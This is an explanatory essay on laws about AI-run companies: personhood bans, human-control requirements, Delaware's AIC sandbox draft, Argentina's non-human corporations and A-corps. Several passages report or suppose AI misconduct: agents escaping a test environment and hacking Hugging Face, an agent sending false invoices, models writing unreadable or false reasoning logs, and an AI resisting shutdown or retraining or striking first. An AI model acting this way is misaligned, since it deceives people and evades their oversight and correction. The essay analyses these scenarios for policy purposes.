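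Oklahoma's House passed a simpler ban on AI personhood by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026), but the bill did not become law. HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026) reports that the bill's sponsor, Cody Maynard, told reporters he would look at bringing back some of his AI proposals.

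President Trump's December 2025 order is the main federal obstacle to these state bills. It called for a "minimally burdensome national policy framework for AI" and created a task force to challenge state laws that conflict with that policy. *Bills would prohibit AI from being spouses, therapists and managers* (Didonna, 2026) reports that Moon said his Missouri bill was compatible with the order, while Jared Hankinson of the state's Chamber of Commerce feared a conflict and costly litigation.

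An executive order cannot override a state statute on its own. Federal pre-emption, in which federal law displaces state law, needs an act of Congress or a regulation based on one. So far the order seems to have worked mainly as political pressure, and not very consistently, since Tennessee enacted its ban four months later. The task force would have little reason to challenge a law like Tennessee's, which costs AI companies almost nothing. Ohio's liability rules would be a much more likely target. SB 1012 provided that federal law would prevail over it in any conflict.

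The only lawsuit that The Regulatory Review mentions was brought by the Nonhuman Rights Project, an animal-rights group, which argues that Utah's law breaches the separation of powers. The case does not involve pre-emption and was still pending in June 2026.

### Three cases

The wording matters most when someone tries to get round it. Suppose there are three businesses. The first is a corporation whose shareholders elect an AI system to the board. The second is a corporation whose only director is a human who signs whatever an AI proposes. The third is an ordinary LLC with one human member and an operating agreement that commits it to doing whatever a certain program decides. The texts would treat them roughly as follows.

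| Text | AI elected as director | Human director who always obeys an AI | LLC agreement that defers to software |
|---|---|---|---|
| The four enacted laws | No express ban, but an AI can't fill a post reserved for a "person" | Not covered | Not covered |
| Ohio HB 469, Missouri SB 859 and HB 1769 | Appointment void | Office ban probably useless; liability rules apply if there is harm | Arguably void, as a "similar role" |
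| SB 1012, committee version | Appointment void | Covered if the company authorised the AI to decide | Covered for major decisions |
| SB 1012, as the Senate passed it | Barred | Probably not covered | Arguable, if the software holds a "position" |

The bills clearly cover an AI elected as a director, because the words "director" and "appointed" fit it exactly, though in states that already require human directors the bills add nothing on this point. It is less clear whether they cover a non-voting observer such as Aiden Insight, but a role without a vote is probably not "similar" to a director's.

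In the case of the obedient director, a prosecutor or claimant could argue from the word "serve" that an AI whose proposals always become company policy serves as a director, whoever signs the resolutions. But Ohio's only remedy is to void a "purported appointment", and here nobody has appointed the AI and the human's appointment is valid. SB 1012's committee version would have come closer to covering this case, because a standing resolution to follow the AI would have authorised it to make final decisions. But if the director obeyed merely out of habit, the company could reply that the AI only advised and that the director always had the last word.

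The liability rules are more useful against this arrangement. Suppose the AI has the company sell faulty heaters, the resulting fires cause $2 million of damage and the company has $50,000. Ordinarily the victims could recover the rest from the director only by proving personal fault. Under the Ohio bill they could argue that the director was a "user" who "employed the AI", and so was responsible for the harm without further proof. The bill doesn't define "user", so the argument might fail, but the risk of liability might make some front men read documents before signing them.

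Victims would find it harder to hold a rich owner liable if the owner had hired a penniless director. One of the three grounds for piercing the veil is "direct control" over decisions about the AI, and an owner who left the whole business to the AI could deny having exercised any. The victims would then have to show that the owner deliberately underfunded the company or used it to deflect liability, or argue that the owner personally deployed the AI and so was responsible as its "owner" under the bill. The duty of oversight would help them, since an owner who supervised nothing would struggle to show "proper" control measures. That duty is a small step towards requiring a human with real control over the company, but it matters only after someone has suffered harm.

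The ban on office is more likely to apply to the LLC than to the corporation with an obedient director, because the LLC's agreement puts the software's authority in writing. Managing an LLC means making its decisions, so a court could well treat the clause as designating the program for a role similar to a manager's. The human member could answer that the agreement appoints nobody and only sets a rule for decisions, much as a contract may tie a price to a published index. The committee version of SB 1012 would have made that argument difficult, because an agreement that gives software the final say plainly authorises it to decide. If the clause were void, the human member would normally take over.

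But the member could also delete the clause and follow the program anyway, which would be another case of an obedient human. In Bayern's LLCs, which have no members, voiding the clause would do more, because nobody would be left with authority to run the company. The ban on AI ownership would hardly affect either kind of LLC, because the LLC is a person under the bill and holds the assets in its own name, so the software never needs to own them.

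### Whether victims would have anyone to sue

Critics of the Ohio bill object that it would make the AI impossible to sue. Someone might launch an AI agent and then die, while the agent keeps running, pays for its own computing and holds enough bitcoin to compensate the people it harms. It might even admit fault and offer to pay. But only a legal person can be sued, and section 1357.08 would void "any attempt to hold an AI system liable".

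The bill handles the ordinary case fairly well. The victim sues the owner or user who directed or employed the AI, and can also sue the developer if a defect caused the harm. Under the property rule, the AI's bitcoin belongs to the person responsible for the AI, so a claimant who wins against that person has a claim on it. If that person has died, the claim would normally be against the estate. If the AI works through a company, the company can be sued whether or not the AI is a person.

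AI Frontiers raises the related worry that when an agent acts on its own initiative, it may be hard to prove that any particular human or company was at fault. Ohio's bill addresses this more directly than a plain ban on personhood would, because it makes the owner or user responsible for harm the AI causes, "whether used as intended or misused". If courts read those words literally, the victim would not have to prove fault. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio* objects that banning personhood does not sharpen corporate accountability. That objection is much stronger against the four enacted laws than against Ohio's bill, because the text of their bans contains no such liability rule.

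The liability rules fail when nobody can identify the owner or user, or when that person has no money and the developer did nothing wrong. Letting victims sue the AI probably wouldn't help much. An AI willing to pay could send bitcoin without being sued. To collect from an unwilling one, a court would need its cryptographic keys or the cooperation of whoever hosts it, and recognizing the AI as a legal person wouldn't provide either.

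## The case for requiring a human with real control

Bans on AI personhood mostly don't reach companies run by software, because the company is already a legal person and the software doesn't need to be one. Erik Hoel, a neuroscientist, and Anthony Aguirre, president of the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with extreme risks from technology, want a rule aimed at the company itself. In *The Rights Monster* (2026), they recommend that the law require "natural-person control" over AI systems. For companies, according to Markovic's *AI-run companies could copy themselves to dodge the law* (2026), this means that every company formed or doing business in a jurisdiction would need a named human who really controls it and answers for its conduct.

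Britain already requires every company to have a human director, but that person only has to hold the office. Under Hoel and Aguirre's rule, a validly appointed director who signs whatever an AI proposes would not count. The rule also covers companies that only operate in a jurisdiction, so registering abroad would not by itself avoid it.

### Company rights with no human behind them

Most of *The Rights Monster* is about whether AI systems could deserve the kind of rights humans have, and Hoel and Aguirre conclude that present systems do not. They worry about companies because company law could give an AI many of the same powers without anyone deciding that it deserved them. Over several centuries companies have acquired many rights, including the right to spend money on elections. Hoel (2026), in *Here on the threshold of an AI “rights monster”*, argues that an AI running a company would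 inherit them all. Strictly, the company would still hold the rights, but the AI would decide how to use them, so the effect on an election would be much the same.

The historian Yuval Noah Harari made a similar argument in mid-2026, in reply to a proposal by Argentina's president, Javier Milei, for "non-human corporations". The Irish Times' *Argentina’s AI chief executives are a scary thought* reports his warning that such companies could own assets, sue people and fund political campaigns. Harari thinks a country that allowed them might become an "AI state", where these companies would in effect rule the people.

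The Future of Life Institute puts more weight on liability. In *Should AIs be people too?*, Brakel (2026) describes a firm that sets up an AI entity, has it take decisions too risky for the firm itself, and lets it fail when things go wrong. Brakel uses this example to argue against making AI systems legal persons, and compares the entity to a foreign subsidiary. But as the comparison shows, a firm could do the same today with an ordinary LLC and an AI manager. The argument therefore supports requiring human control at least as well as it supports banning AI personhood.

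Brakel also writes that an identifiable human director stands behind every decision of an existing corporation, which is an overstatement. The pay rise that Bayern's colleague got from a bulk computer process may be a counterexample. Brakel's point about public opinion is better supported. In a June 2026 poll, 77 per cent of registered voters said AI should always be a tool under human control, and 11 per cent said advanced systems should eventually be eligible for legal rights or personhood. Agreeing with the first statement doesn't commit anyone to a particular rule about companies, but the poll suggests that a control requirement would be fairly popular.

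### Why fines might not be enough

Hoel and Aguirre call a company that AI runs without humans a "machine corporation", or M-corp. At worst, an M-corp that breaks the law faces a fine or dissolution, so breaking a rule makes financial sense whenever the expected profit exceeds the expected fine. Suppose a fraud would earn $10 million and carries a one-in-five chance of a $30 million fine. The expected fine is $6 million, which is less than the fraud would earn. A human chief executive making the same calculation must also consider the chance of going to prison, a penalty the company can't take on for them.

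Raising the fine above $50 million would make the fraud lose money on average only if the company could pay the fine. A company that owns $12 million can lose only $12 million, and it may have moved most of that elsewhere by the time of the trial.

Dissolution ought to be the stronger threat, but it may not deter a large group of AI-run companies. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) points out that states create companies and may dissolve them by legal process, so switching off an AI-run company raises none of the problems of ending a being with inherent rights. That is correct for a single company, but Hoel and Aguirre imagine thousands of M-corps, registered in the Marshall Islands and acting together. In Markovic's account of the scenario, when a regulator pursues one, the group immediately files court challenges, moves any assets within reach to sister companies and forms new companies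 to hold them. If an AI agent can form an LLC in a single conversation, as the financial service Meow advertises, losing one company hardly sets the group back.

Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank makes an economic version of this argument in an abstract reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026). He argues that AI entities would cost almost nothing to create, so their owners could split a business among many of them, each with very little capital. For example, if one company with $1 million runs 100 delivery robots, a person injured by a robot can claim against the whole $1 million. If the business is split into 100 companies, each with one robot and $10,000, the victim can get at most $10,000. Zucca is writing about AI systems that are legal persons themselves, but the same arithmetic applies to ordinary LLCs.

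Harari has almost the opposite worry about sanctions. He argues that an AI chief executive would not exist outside the company, so bankruptcy would be death for it and it would presumably do anything to avoid it. Such an AI would fear dissolution far more than an M-corp with a thousand sister companies would. Both arguments could be right about different companies. A regulator could deter Harari's AI fairly easily until the business got into financial trouble, but the AI might then become very dangerous.

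It is also unclear whether punishment means anything to an AI. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) argues that the law is hard to enforce against AI systems because these systems do not yet have bodies or feelings that a penalty could affect. Brakel says nobody knows whether taking money from an AI is anything like fining a person.

The case against fines is much weaker when the company has human owners, because they lose money when it pays a fine, and a prosecutor can charge an owner who knew about the fraud. The case also relies on the assumption that an AI manager would commit any profitable crime. In Andon Labs' trial of online businesses, one model refused to enter a false birth date and another made one up. Fear of prison doesn't explain either choice. Whether M-corps would obey the law depends heavily on how developers train the models.

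The Irish Times column makes a different objection, that ordinary companies, from the Dutch East India Company to today's fossil fuel firms, already pursue profit regardless of the harm to people. The law has restrained human managers poorly, but that is hardly a reason to remove the threat of prison as well.

### Proving what an AI-run company intended

Many serious offences, including fraud, require intent, and a company's guilt usually depends on what its employees intended. An M-corp may have no employees, in which case the closest evidence of intent is its reasoning logs, the text a model writes while it works through a task. A prosecutor might have to search millions or billions of documents, and some developers are training models to reason in formats that are harder for humans to read, which researchers call neuralese.

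The number of documents is probably the smaller problem, because prosecutors could use AI to search the logs. The logs also contain a transcript of the AI's thoughts, something human fraudsters don't leave. Investigators have already reconstructed one large incident, in which agents running on OpenAI's models escaped a test environment in July 2026 and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. By late August, the research organisations METR and Redwood Research had found that around 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board and around 700 took part in the attack, as Slabe recounts in *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (2026).

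But it is harder to find a guilty mind among the participants than to count them. OpenAI's account mentions agents adopting each other's goals, so it is hard to say which of the 700 a court should examine. Even a clear log might not be enough. The sentence "the buyer will never notice" would be strong evidence of fraud if an employee wrote it, but if software wrote it, a court would first have to decide whether a program's reasoning can count as the company's state of mind. Jain's account of Indian law suggests that it can't.

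A human with real control would give the court a human mind to examine. A supervisor who knew nothing about a particular fraud might well be innocent of it, so the requirement would also need a duty to supervise. Slabe proposes a new corporate offence for preventable harm by AI agents. Such an offence could let a court ask what the company should have prevented, which is much easier to answer than what its software meant to do.

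### What the control requirement would catch

The structures that Bayern and Byrnes describe would fare differently under a control requirement than under a ban on AIs holding office. Two LLCs that own each other may satisfy most US statutes, but no human controls either of them, so both would fail the requirement. A corporation would also fail if its only director had agreed to sign whatever the AI proposed.

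Everything, Inc., Byrnes's imaginary company with 100,000 ventures, is a harder case. Its owner can shut down any venture but has almost no time to look at each one. The owner has "real control" if that means the power to overrule the AI, but not if it means using that power with some understanding of the business. The second definition would make the rule far more demanding and far harder for courts to apply.

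Hoel and Aguirre suggest enforcing the rule partly through banks. The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body, sets the international standards against money laundering. Updated standards could cut M-corps off from the banking system. *Multi-Jurisdictional Legal Identity Assurance for Capability Gating* (2026) describes a similar check. A gatekeeper would follow the chain of control behind an applicant, through any companies and machines, until it reached a human or a point of fiduciary accountability. If it reached neither, the applicant would stay dormant. An AI that can act beyond a scope fixed in advance would also need live human control, or a live means of recovering control, to become active.

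A check that traces a company's ownership to a human should stop two LLCs that own each other, because the chain of ownership runs in a circle. A front man would pass it, because he is human and the chain ends with him. To catch him, banks would need to ask what he actually does.

### A registry, readable reasoning and developer liability

Hoel and Aguirre's next remedy is a national registry that would give every AI agent an identifier, like a car's licence plate, and tie it to a human supervisor. Someone who received a false invoice from an unknown agent could then find a human to pursue. The registry would also help with agents that have no principal, the person or company an agent acts for. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) explains that this can happen by design, when someone sets up an agent to act on its own behalf, or by circumstance, when an agent outlives or becomes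 detached from its principal. An agent without a supervisor could not register. If a supervisor died, the entry would be out of date, and a law could require banks and hosting companies to suspend the agent until somebody took over.

Licence plates work because cars are easy to count. AI agents are harder to count because one system may consist of models, instances, threads and subagents. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes attaching their actions to a company instead. The company, an "A-corp", would have human owners, but AI systems would run it without continuous human oversight. The registry would then not have to decide whether 1,200 cooperating agents need 1,200 plates or one. But an owner who never looks at the business would meet the ownership requirement, so the proposal gives up most of what Hoel and Aguirre want. Their own registry could have a similar weakness if one supervisor's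 name appeared beside all 1,200 agents. Victims would know whom to sue, but the listing would be poor evidence that anyone was supervising the agents.

The ban on AI reasoning that people cannot read is meant to preserve evidence. Hoel and Aguirre want an AI's decisions to be readable in court so that the AI can't act as a shield against liability. An inspector could check for readable logs before anyone was harmed, which is an advantage over rules that apply only afterwards. But a readable log may still be false, since a system could write an innocent explanation for a decision it made on other grounds. The ban would also need to specify how long companies must keep the logs.

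Finally, Hoel and Aguirre want developers who build opaque agents to bear more of the liability for harm those agents cause. Zucca's abstract gives a further reason to hold developers liable. When many entities run on the same model, one defect can cause harm through all of them at once, so the losses don't average out as they do among unrelated businesses. Zucca concludes that the developer's incentives then matter most, yet under current rules developers bear only a small fraction of the harm their defects cause.

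Developer liability is practical because it works even if the human inside the company is a fraud. But it would meet the most resistance, judging by the industry's response to the Missouri bills. It also wouldn't ensure that a human makes the company's decisions, since a developer could pay every claim in full while its customers left their businesses entirely to the software.

### California's AB 316

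California already has a liability rule of this general kind. Since 1 January 2026, AB 316 has barred defendants who developed, modified or used AI from defending against a claim for harm by arguing that the AI caused it on its own. Two of Missouri's failed bills had a similar clause.

Suppose a woman in Fresno lets an AI run her heater business. Without telling her, it switches to a cheaper supplier, and one of the new heaters burns down a customer's house. If the customer sues her, AB 316 bars her from arguing that she chose nothing and the software acted alone. The developer can't use that defense either if the customer sues it too. The customer still has to prove the rest of the claim, for example that the heater was defective or that somebody was careless.

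Defendants also keep their other arguments. *Humans Have Rights. Machines Do Not* (Stanger and Schneier, 2026) lists several that AI companies have tried. In a lawsuit over the suicide of a fourteen-year-old, Character.AI argued that its chatbot's words were speech its users had a right to receive, and that it supplied a service, not a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida accepted neither argument. In a suit over the death of a sixteen-year-old, OpenAI argued that the claims would restrain protected speech, that it offered ChatGPT "as is" and that the boy had circumvented the safeguards. None of these arguments depends on the AI having acted alone, so a law like AB 316 doesn't exclude them. Such a law matters most for agents that work with little instruction, because the excuse that the AI acted alone would be most plausible there.

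AB 316 therefore helps keep humans liable. The heater seller can't defend herself by blaming her software, and neither can anyone else who used it. If she trades through an LLC, the defendant may be the LLC, and the customer will face the usual problem that it has no money. But AB 316 does not require her to control anything. She could leave every decision to the AI for ten years and still comply, because the law restricts only what she may argue in court, not how she runs the business.

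Liability may encourage control indirectly, since people who must pay damages have a reason to supervise the AI. But it gives them no financial reason to add oversight that costs more than the damages it prevents. If the AI makes fewer expensive mistakes than its owner does, the owner saves money by leaving it alone. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* warns that each handover from humans to agents can look reasonable and stay well controlled while the cumulative effect is "a gradual human disempowerment". Companies have little commercial reason to prevent this, because the harms include lost dignity at work and less power for people to direct their own lives, and it would be very difficult to sue anyone for them. People who worry about this therefore need a rule about who makes the decisions.

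### People who take money to be the accountable human

Hoel and Aguirre admit that they haven't worked out how to stop people from taking money to act as the accountable human. Such a person would be the front man that sceptics describe, so a control requirement still faces Byrnes's objection. Hoel and Aguirre also leave open how far one jurisdiction could restrict companies formed in another.

Requiring human control changes the front man's legal position. A human director who signs for an AI helps the company comply with a ban on AIs holding office, but the same arrangement would violate a control requirement, and the legislature could punish both him and whoever pays him. A prosecutor would have to prove only that the named human did not control the company, not what the AI intended. The police can question him about that, and LoPucki reports that front men in ordinary criminal cases usually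 confess.

Supporters of the requirement can also reply that a rule can be useful even if some people evade it. Plenty of people evade tax, but governments still collect most of what they are owed, and few people conclude that tax law is pointless. A rule's usefulness depends on how hard evasion is and how large an evader can grow before someone notices. A control requirement could do well on both counts, because every company would need a person, and software can't copy people. A group of 5,000 M-corps would need 5,000 front men, any of whom might talk to the police or steal the money, or it would have to reuse the same few people.

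Two of the nominee directors LoPucki describes each held more than 4,000 posts, which shows that one person can nominally direct thousands of companies where nobody objects. But someone who works 2,000 hours a year could give each of 4,000 companies only half an hour a year, and a public register would show how many posts that person held. The law could presume that such a person controls none of the companies. That presumption would not help with Everything, Inc., a single company that needs only one human.

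The reply is most convincing if the aim is to reduce fraud and compensate victims, since a rule that prevents most M-corps should prevent much of the harm they would do. It is less convincing if a single evader could do irreparable damage, or if AI-run companies are so profitable that they drive law-abiding rivals out of business. Byrnes expects profits on that scale. The reply also treats evasion as the main danger, but the directors in Cotton-Barratt's imagined 2041 are not evading the rule. They could overrule their AI systems at any time, though they seldom do, and a court might reasonably find that they have real control.

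## The case for giving AI-run firms a legal form of their own

Hoel and Aguirre want the law to keep a human in control of every company. Others accept that AI will run some companies whatever the law says, and want governments to give those companies a recognised legal form with conditions attached. They include John Nay, who heads the AI company Norm Ai, and Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, Delaware's Secretary of State. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026) argue in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* that a ban is unlikely to succeed. If the United States offers no legal form for AI-run businesses, they expect these businesses to move offshore or onto anonymous networks that no court can reach. A registered company at least gives victims something to sue and lets officials see what the AI is doing.

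Norm Ai and Delaware both have an interest in the outcome. Norm Ai leads the partnership that is developing the rules with industry. Delaware collects more than $2 billion in company taxes and fees, about a third of its revenue, according to the local news site Spotlight Delaware. Patibanda-Sanchez told a June meeting that a new type of company would be a "huge benefit" to that revenue. These interests are a good reason to read the proposed law closely, though they don't refute the argument.

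The proposal also has a more modest goal than Hoel and Aguirre's. If an AI is openly the manager, nobody expects humans to make the decisions, so the law can at most ensure that some human or company answers for the harm.

### Argentina's non-human corporations

President Javier Milei's government sent Congress a bill in May 2026 to replace Argentina's 1972 company law. The bill adds "automated companies" and decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), which run on rules written into blockchain software, according to *Sturzenegger defendió la reforma que abre la puerta a empresas con IA* (Muñoz, 2026). AI agents or robots could run such a company without needing human shareholders. The government also promises low corporate taxes and no regulation of AI itself to attract technology investment, according to *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (The Next Web,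 2026).

Milei makes an argument close to Nay's in reply to critics such as Harari. Milei says a legal category would make AI-run businesses easier to regulate, because officials would have a named company to deal with instead of unaccountable software. Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's AI division, sided with Harari and wrote that AI agents deserve no more legal standing than a laptop. That objection is stronger against making AI systems legal persons than against this bill, which would give the rights to the company.

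The bill relies on humans more than its name suggests. Even its most autonomous version, modelled on a DAO, requires:

- a legal representative, who acts for the company whenever something needs a human signature;
- a promoter, who has unlimited liability for the company's obligations at formation;
- a compliance officer, wherever the rules against money laundering apply.

Directors who configure or supervise an AI system also remain answerable for what it does. But the legal representative and the promoter need not make any of the company's business decisions. The representative would sign for an AI as a front man does, only openly. The promoter offers victims more protection because he has unlimited liability, which the founders of an ordinary company normally don't. But his liability may not cover a fraud the company commits three years after its formation, and victims could recover no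 more than he owns. A student with $500 in the bank could accept unlimited liability for a small fee and lose almost nothing.

Federico Sturzenegger, the deregulation minister, told a Senate committee in June that there was no reason to think non-human companies would be less safe (Ybarra, 2026, *Sturzenegger fue al Senado y defendió la creación de sociedades no humanas*). Critics worried about liability, state control, money laundering and jobs. The bill then stalled until the ruling party revived it on 11 August (Ybarra, 2026, *Senado*). It was still in committee on 19 August, where specialists disagreed about it (La Prensa, 2026, *El Senado retomó el debate sobre reforma de la Ley de Sociedades*).

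### Delaware's sandbox

The Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026) would create a new type of company, the artificial intelligence company (AIC). Initially, AICs could exist only inside a regulatory sandbox, a temporary programme in which officials relax some rules for firms testing something new. The act is still a draft, dated 2 June. Legislators will probably consider it in 2027, and it needs a three-fifths majority in each chamber because it imposes a tax.

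A firm would apply to a committee whose voting members include the Secretary of State, the Attorney General and the Chief Justice of the state's Supreme Court. It would describe the business and its risks, list the state rules it wants to be exempt from, and swear that it can shut the AI agent down. Any agency that enforces one of those rules could veto the exemption. A successful applicant would form an AIC and have 24 months to finish its test. Criminal and consumer protection law would still apply. Officials could end the test early and order the AIC dissolved.

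Before dealing with anyone, the AIC would have to disclose which firm is behind it, when the test ends, how to complain, and that Delaware does not endorse it. The firm would also have to keep its records for at least two years after leaving the programme, including everything the AI agent received or produced in the business. Hoel and Aguirre's proposal for readable reasoning would need a similar rule.

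The draft allows tests only with a "counterparty", which it defines as an entity, a term that excludes individuals. So an AIC could apparently sell heaters to shops but not to homeowners. That should spare consumers most of the direct risk, but it would not protect a pedestrian from an AIC's delivery robot.

### One member and an AI manager

Under section 81-401, an AIC has exactly one member. The member designates an AI agent as manager, and the agent runs the business without routine human supervision. Since an AI is not a legal person, the draft defines "person" to include an AI agent when the word refers to the manager. If an AIC is left without an AI manager, the member must appoint a replacement within 30 days and run the company in the meantime. A court may dissolve an AIC that has had no AI agent for 30 days.

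The draft gives the member most of the powers needed for real control, but no clear duty to use them. The member can read every record, retrain the agent and dissolve the company at any time. Under section 81-702, only the member may sue in the company's name to enforce its rights, although John Mark Zeberkiewicz, the lawyer who led the drafting, told Spotlight Delaware that AI agents might file lawsuits. The member owes the company a general duty of care, but as long as only the member can sue on the company's behalf, nobody else can easily enforce that duty.

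Disclosure rules are stricter than for an ordinary LLC. The company's name must contain "Artificial Intelligence Company" or "AIC". Its public certificate must name the member, state that an AI agent manages the business, and describe that business in reasonable detail rather than as "any lawful activity". An AIC that registered to sell heaters and then started trading cryptocurrency would be acting outside its stated purpose, and a court could dissolve it for that.

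The draft also rules out Bayern's memberless company. An AIC dissolves as soon as it has no members, and its operating agreement cannot change this rule, although Bayern argues that an ordinary LLC's agreement can. A human member automatically loses membership on death or bankruptcy, and a corporate member on dissolution. Once dissolved, the AIC must sell its assets and pay its debts, and it may keep trading only for a reasonable time to get a good price for the business.

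### Capital, intent and the member's liability

Limited liability does not harm victims if the company can pay them, so the draft requires the member to fund the AIC adequately. The Secretary of State would set a minimum. The company's assets must exceed its debts by more than that minimum, and it must hold at least the minimum in cash or cash equivalents. If the minimum were $100,000 and the company owed $300,000, it would need more than $400,000 in assets, including at least $100,000 in cash or equivalents. The company must also have enough capital for its kind of business and be able to pay its debts on time.

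If the AIC falls below the minimum, section 81-402 requires the member to pay in more, and section 81-403 lets the company's creditors enforce that duty. Taken literally, these provisions almost abolish the member's limited liability. Suppose an AIC's heaters cause $2 million of fire damage and the AIC has $150,000. The member would have to pay in the whole difference, plus the minimum. But section 81-303 protects the member from the company's debts "directly or indirectly, by way of contribution or otherwise". This protection is hard to reconcile with the duty to pay in more, and the legislature should decide which it means. Zeberkiewicz says the liability shield is the incentive to join the programme, so he presumably intends the duty to be narrower than it looks.

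To establish criminal or fraudulent intent, section 81-103 of the draft presumes that the AI agent and its company know any fact the agent holds or can derive from its structure, abilities and training. It also presumes that the agent intended its acts and any consequences an ordinarily prudent human would have foreseen. If an AIC had sent the false invoices that one of Bottleneck Labs' agents produced, a claimant would not have to find evidence of intent in the reasoning logs, because the court would presume that the agent meant the recipients to pay for work it had never done.

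This neatly addresses the difficulty of finding a guilty mind in software, but the presumption of knowledge may be much too wide. A model trained on much of the internet can derive an enormous number of facts, perhaps including an obscure warning that a certain heater part fails in cold weather. The draft does not explain what a company would have to show to rebut the presumption.

The presumptions don't extend to the member, who becomes liable mainly in three situations:

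1. The member used the AIC for fraud or a wilful violation of law. The draft defines "wilful" broadly, so that it covers a member who should have known that the law prohibits conduct of that kind.
2. The member caused or allowed the AIC to do business that the member knew, or should have known, was outside its stated purpose.
3. The AIC was underfunded when it did the harm. The member then loses its protection against claims that the AIC was merely its instrument or agent, although the claimant still has to prove such a claim under ordinary law.

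A member who funds the company properly, keeps it to its stated business and otherwise ignores it is therefore fairly safe from liability. That weakens the claim that the new form would increase accountability. Patrick Callahan, who chairs the Delaware committee behind the draft, said that when AI agents trade today there is no clear party to hold accountable. But a firm that uses an AI agent directly makes contracts in its own name and risks its own assets. If it moved the agent into an AIC, creditors from the agent's dealings would generally have a claim only on the AIC. The public would know more about who was behind the business but could often recover less from them.

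### A front man one level up

The draft leaves a gap in identifying who ultimately owns an AIC. Section 81-102 allows the member to be an individual or a Delaware corporation, limited partnership, statutory trust or LLC. During the sandbox, the member could not be an individual, because applicants must be entities and the draft's definition of an entity excludes individuals. Every AIC in the programme would therefore belong to another legal entity, and its public certificate would name only that entity.

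Suppose a man with a fraud conviction wants to run a heater business through an AI. He pays a student to become the only member of Harbor Holdings LLC, which applies to form Harbor AIC. The AIC's certificate names Harbor Holdings, whose own certificate need not name its owner. The AIC must also have a human "member representative" to act for the member, and the student can fill that role. The application must disclose the convictions of "key personnel", but on paper the man has no connection with either company.

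The student probably has an easier job than a front man under a ban on office. AI management is lawful here, so he doesn't have to pretend that he makes the business decisions, which would take some knowledge of heaters. He only has to hide who owns the business.

An AIC might end up owning itself through another company. The draft bars one AIC from being a member of another, which prevents a direct version of Bayern's two companies that own each other. But it does not expressly stop an AIC from owning an ordinary LLC. A founder could have an LLC form the AIC, then transfer the LLC to the AIC. Each company would then have the other as its member, and no human would own either.

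The sandbox committee could catch both schemes by asking who ultimately owns and controls each applicant. It may ask for any information it considers necessary, and an applicant cannot appeal a refusal. It also requires proof that the applicant itself has enough capital, which should exclude a shell company with no money. These checks might work well with a few dozen applicants. But Patibanda-Sanchez hopes to make the AIC a permanent part of state law if the test succeeds, and officials would then have far less time for each company. The legislature could prevent much of this problem in advance by requiring every chain of ownership to end with a named human.

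Some people see a holding company above the AI-run company as a safeguard. *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (Brensing, 2026) proposes that an AI run an operating company with a narrow purpose, under a holding company that humans control and that bears ultimate liability. A pilot with European limited companies is in development. The structure resembles that of Harbor Holdings and Harbor AIC, and whether it protects anyone depends on whether humans really control the holding company.

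### Why an AI might obey liability rules

Yonathan Arbel, Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib would also require their proposed "A-corp" to have human owners, who must identify themselves. A change of ownership would take effect only once it is on the public record. But they doubt that holding humans liable will be enough. *How to Count AIs* compares the problem to a Wal-Mart employee who goes on a murderous rampage. Suing Wal-Mart would do little to prevent the next rampage, because managers usually can't predict one, while the employee can simply choose not to commit one. An owner who carefully deploys an AI may also be unable to foresee what it will do, so the law needs a way to influence the AI directly.

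The proposal would control what the AI can own. Each A-corp would have a secret cryptographic key, and the law would treat an action as the company's only if the AI had signed it with that key or with a more limited token. The managing AI might give one copy of itself a token to read the company's email and another a token to spend up to $100. A supplier's computer would check the token against a public registry, much as a web browser checks that a site is genuine. If a subordinate AI used its token to defraud someone, the A-corp would be liable even if the subordinate had exceeded its instructions.

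The argument that this would make AI systems obey the law goes roughly as follows. An AI needs money and computing power to pursue almost any goal, and it could hold them securely only through an A-corp. If the A-corp injures someone, it has to pay damages, which leaves the AI less to spend on its goals. So even an AI that cares nothing for the law has a reason to take precautions. It also has a reason to give important powers only to other AIs that share its goals, since any others might waste the company's money. A-corps run by AIs that get this wrong will tend to run out of money and be unable to buy computing power, so those that survive should mostly be the careful ones.

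This is a good answer to the objection that the law can't punish something without a body or feelings. The AI doesn't have to fear losing money for a lawsuit to deter it, as long as it can recognise that it will achieve less without the money. But the theory assumes that the AI plans ahead and will want resources later. An AI that could reach its goal this week by spending everything would have little to lose from a lawsuit next year.

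As with any company, the incentive also weakens when the possible harm exceeds what the A-corp owns. *How to Count AIs* favours limited liability for the human owners, partly to encourage people to use the form, but allows for greater liability if experience shows it is needed. The argument is therefore more convincing for well-funded companies that expect to trade for years than for cheap, disposable ones. No jurisdiction has yet tried the A-corp.

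### The argument that AI rights would reduce conflict

Salib and Goldstein, two of the A-corp's inventors, go further in *AI Rights for Human Safety*. They argue that once AI systems can do most economically valuable work at least as well as humans, denying them basic economic rights would make a catastrophic conflict with humans more likely. They would let such systems make contracts, own property and sue over injuries, as companies already can.

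The argument starts with an AI whose goals only partly match its owner's. A company whose AI shares 40 per cent of its goals would prefer one that shares 80 per cent. The AI cannot achieve its own goals if the company shuts it down or retrains it, so it has a reason to resist. That gives the company, and perhaps the government, a stronger reason to disable it, and each side may decide to strike first.

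This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, no matter what the other does, though both would be better off at peace. The payoffs in the table are invented, and higher numbers are better.

| What the two sides do | Without enforceable trade | With enforceable trade |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep the peace | 3 each | 10 each |
| Only one attacks | Attacker 4, other 0 | Attacker 4, other 0 |
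| Both attack | 1 each | 1 each |

Without trade, humans and AI each do better by attacking, whether the other side is peaceful (4 instead of 3) or hostile (1 instead of 0), so both attack and get 1 each. Enforceable trade makes peace more valuable, because each exchange benefits both sides and they can go on trading for a long time. With contract rights, attacking a peaceful partner still gets 4, but staying at peace gets 10. An AI might supply a cure for a cancer in return for computing power, but under present law it could not enforce the bargain if the humans took the cure and kept the computers.

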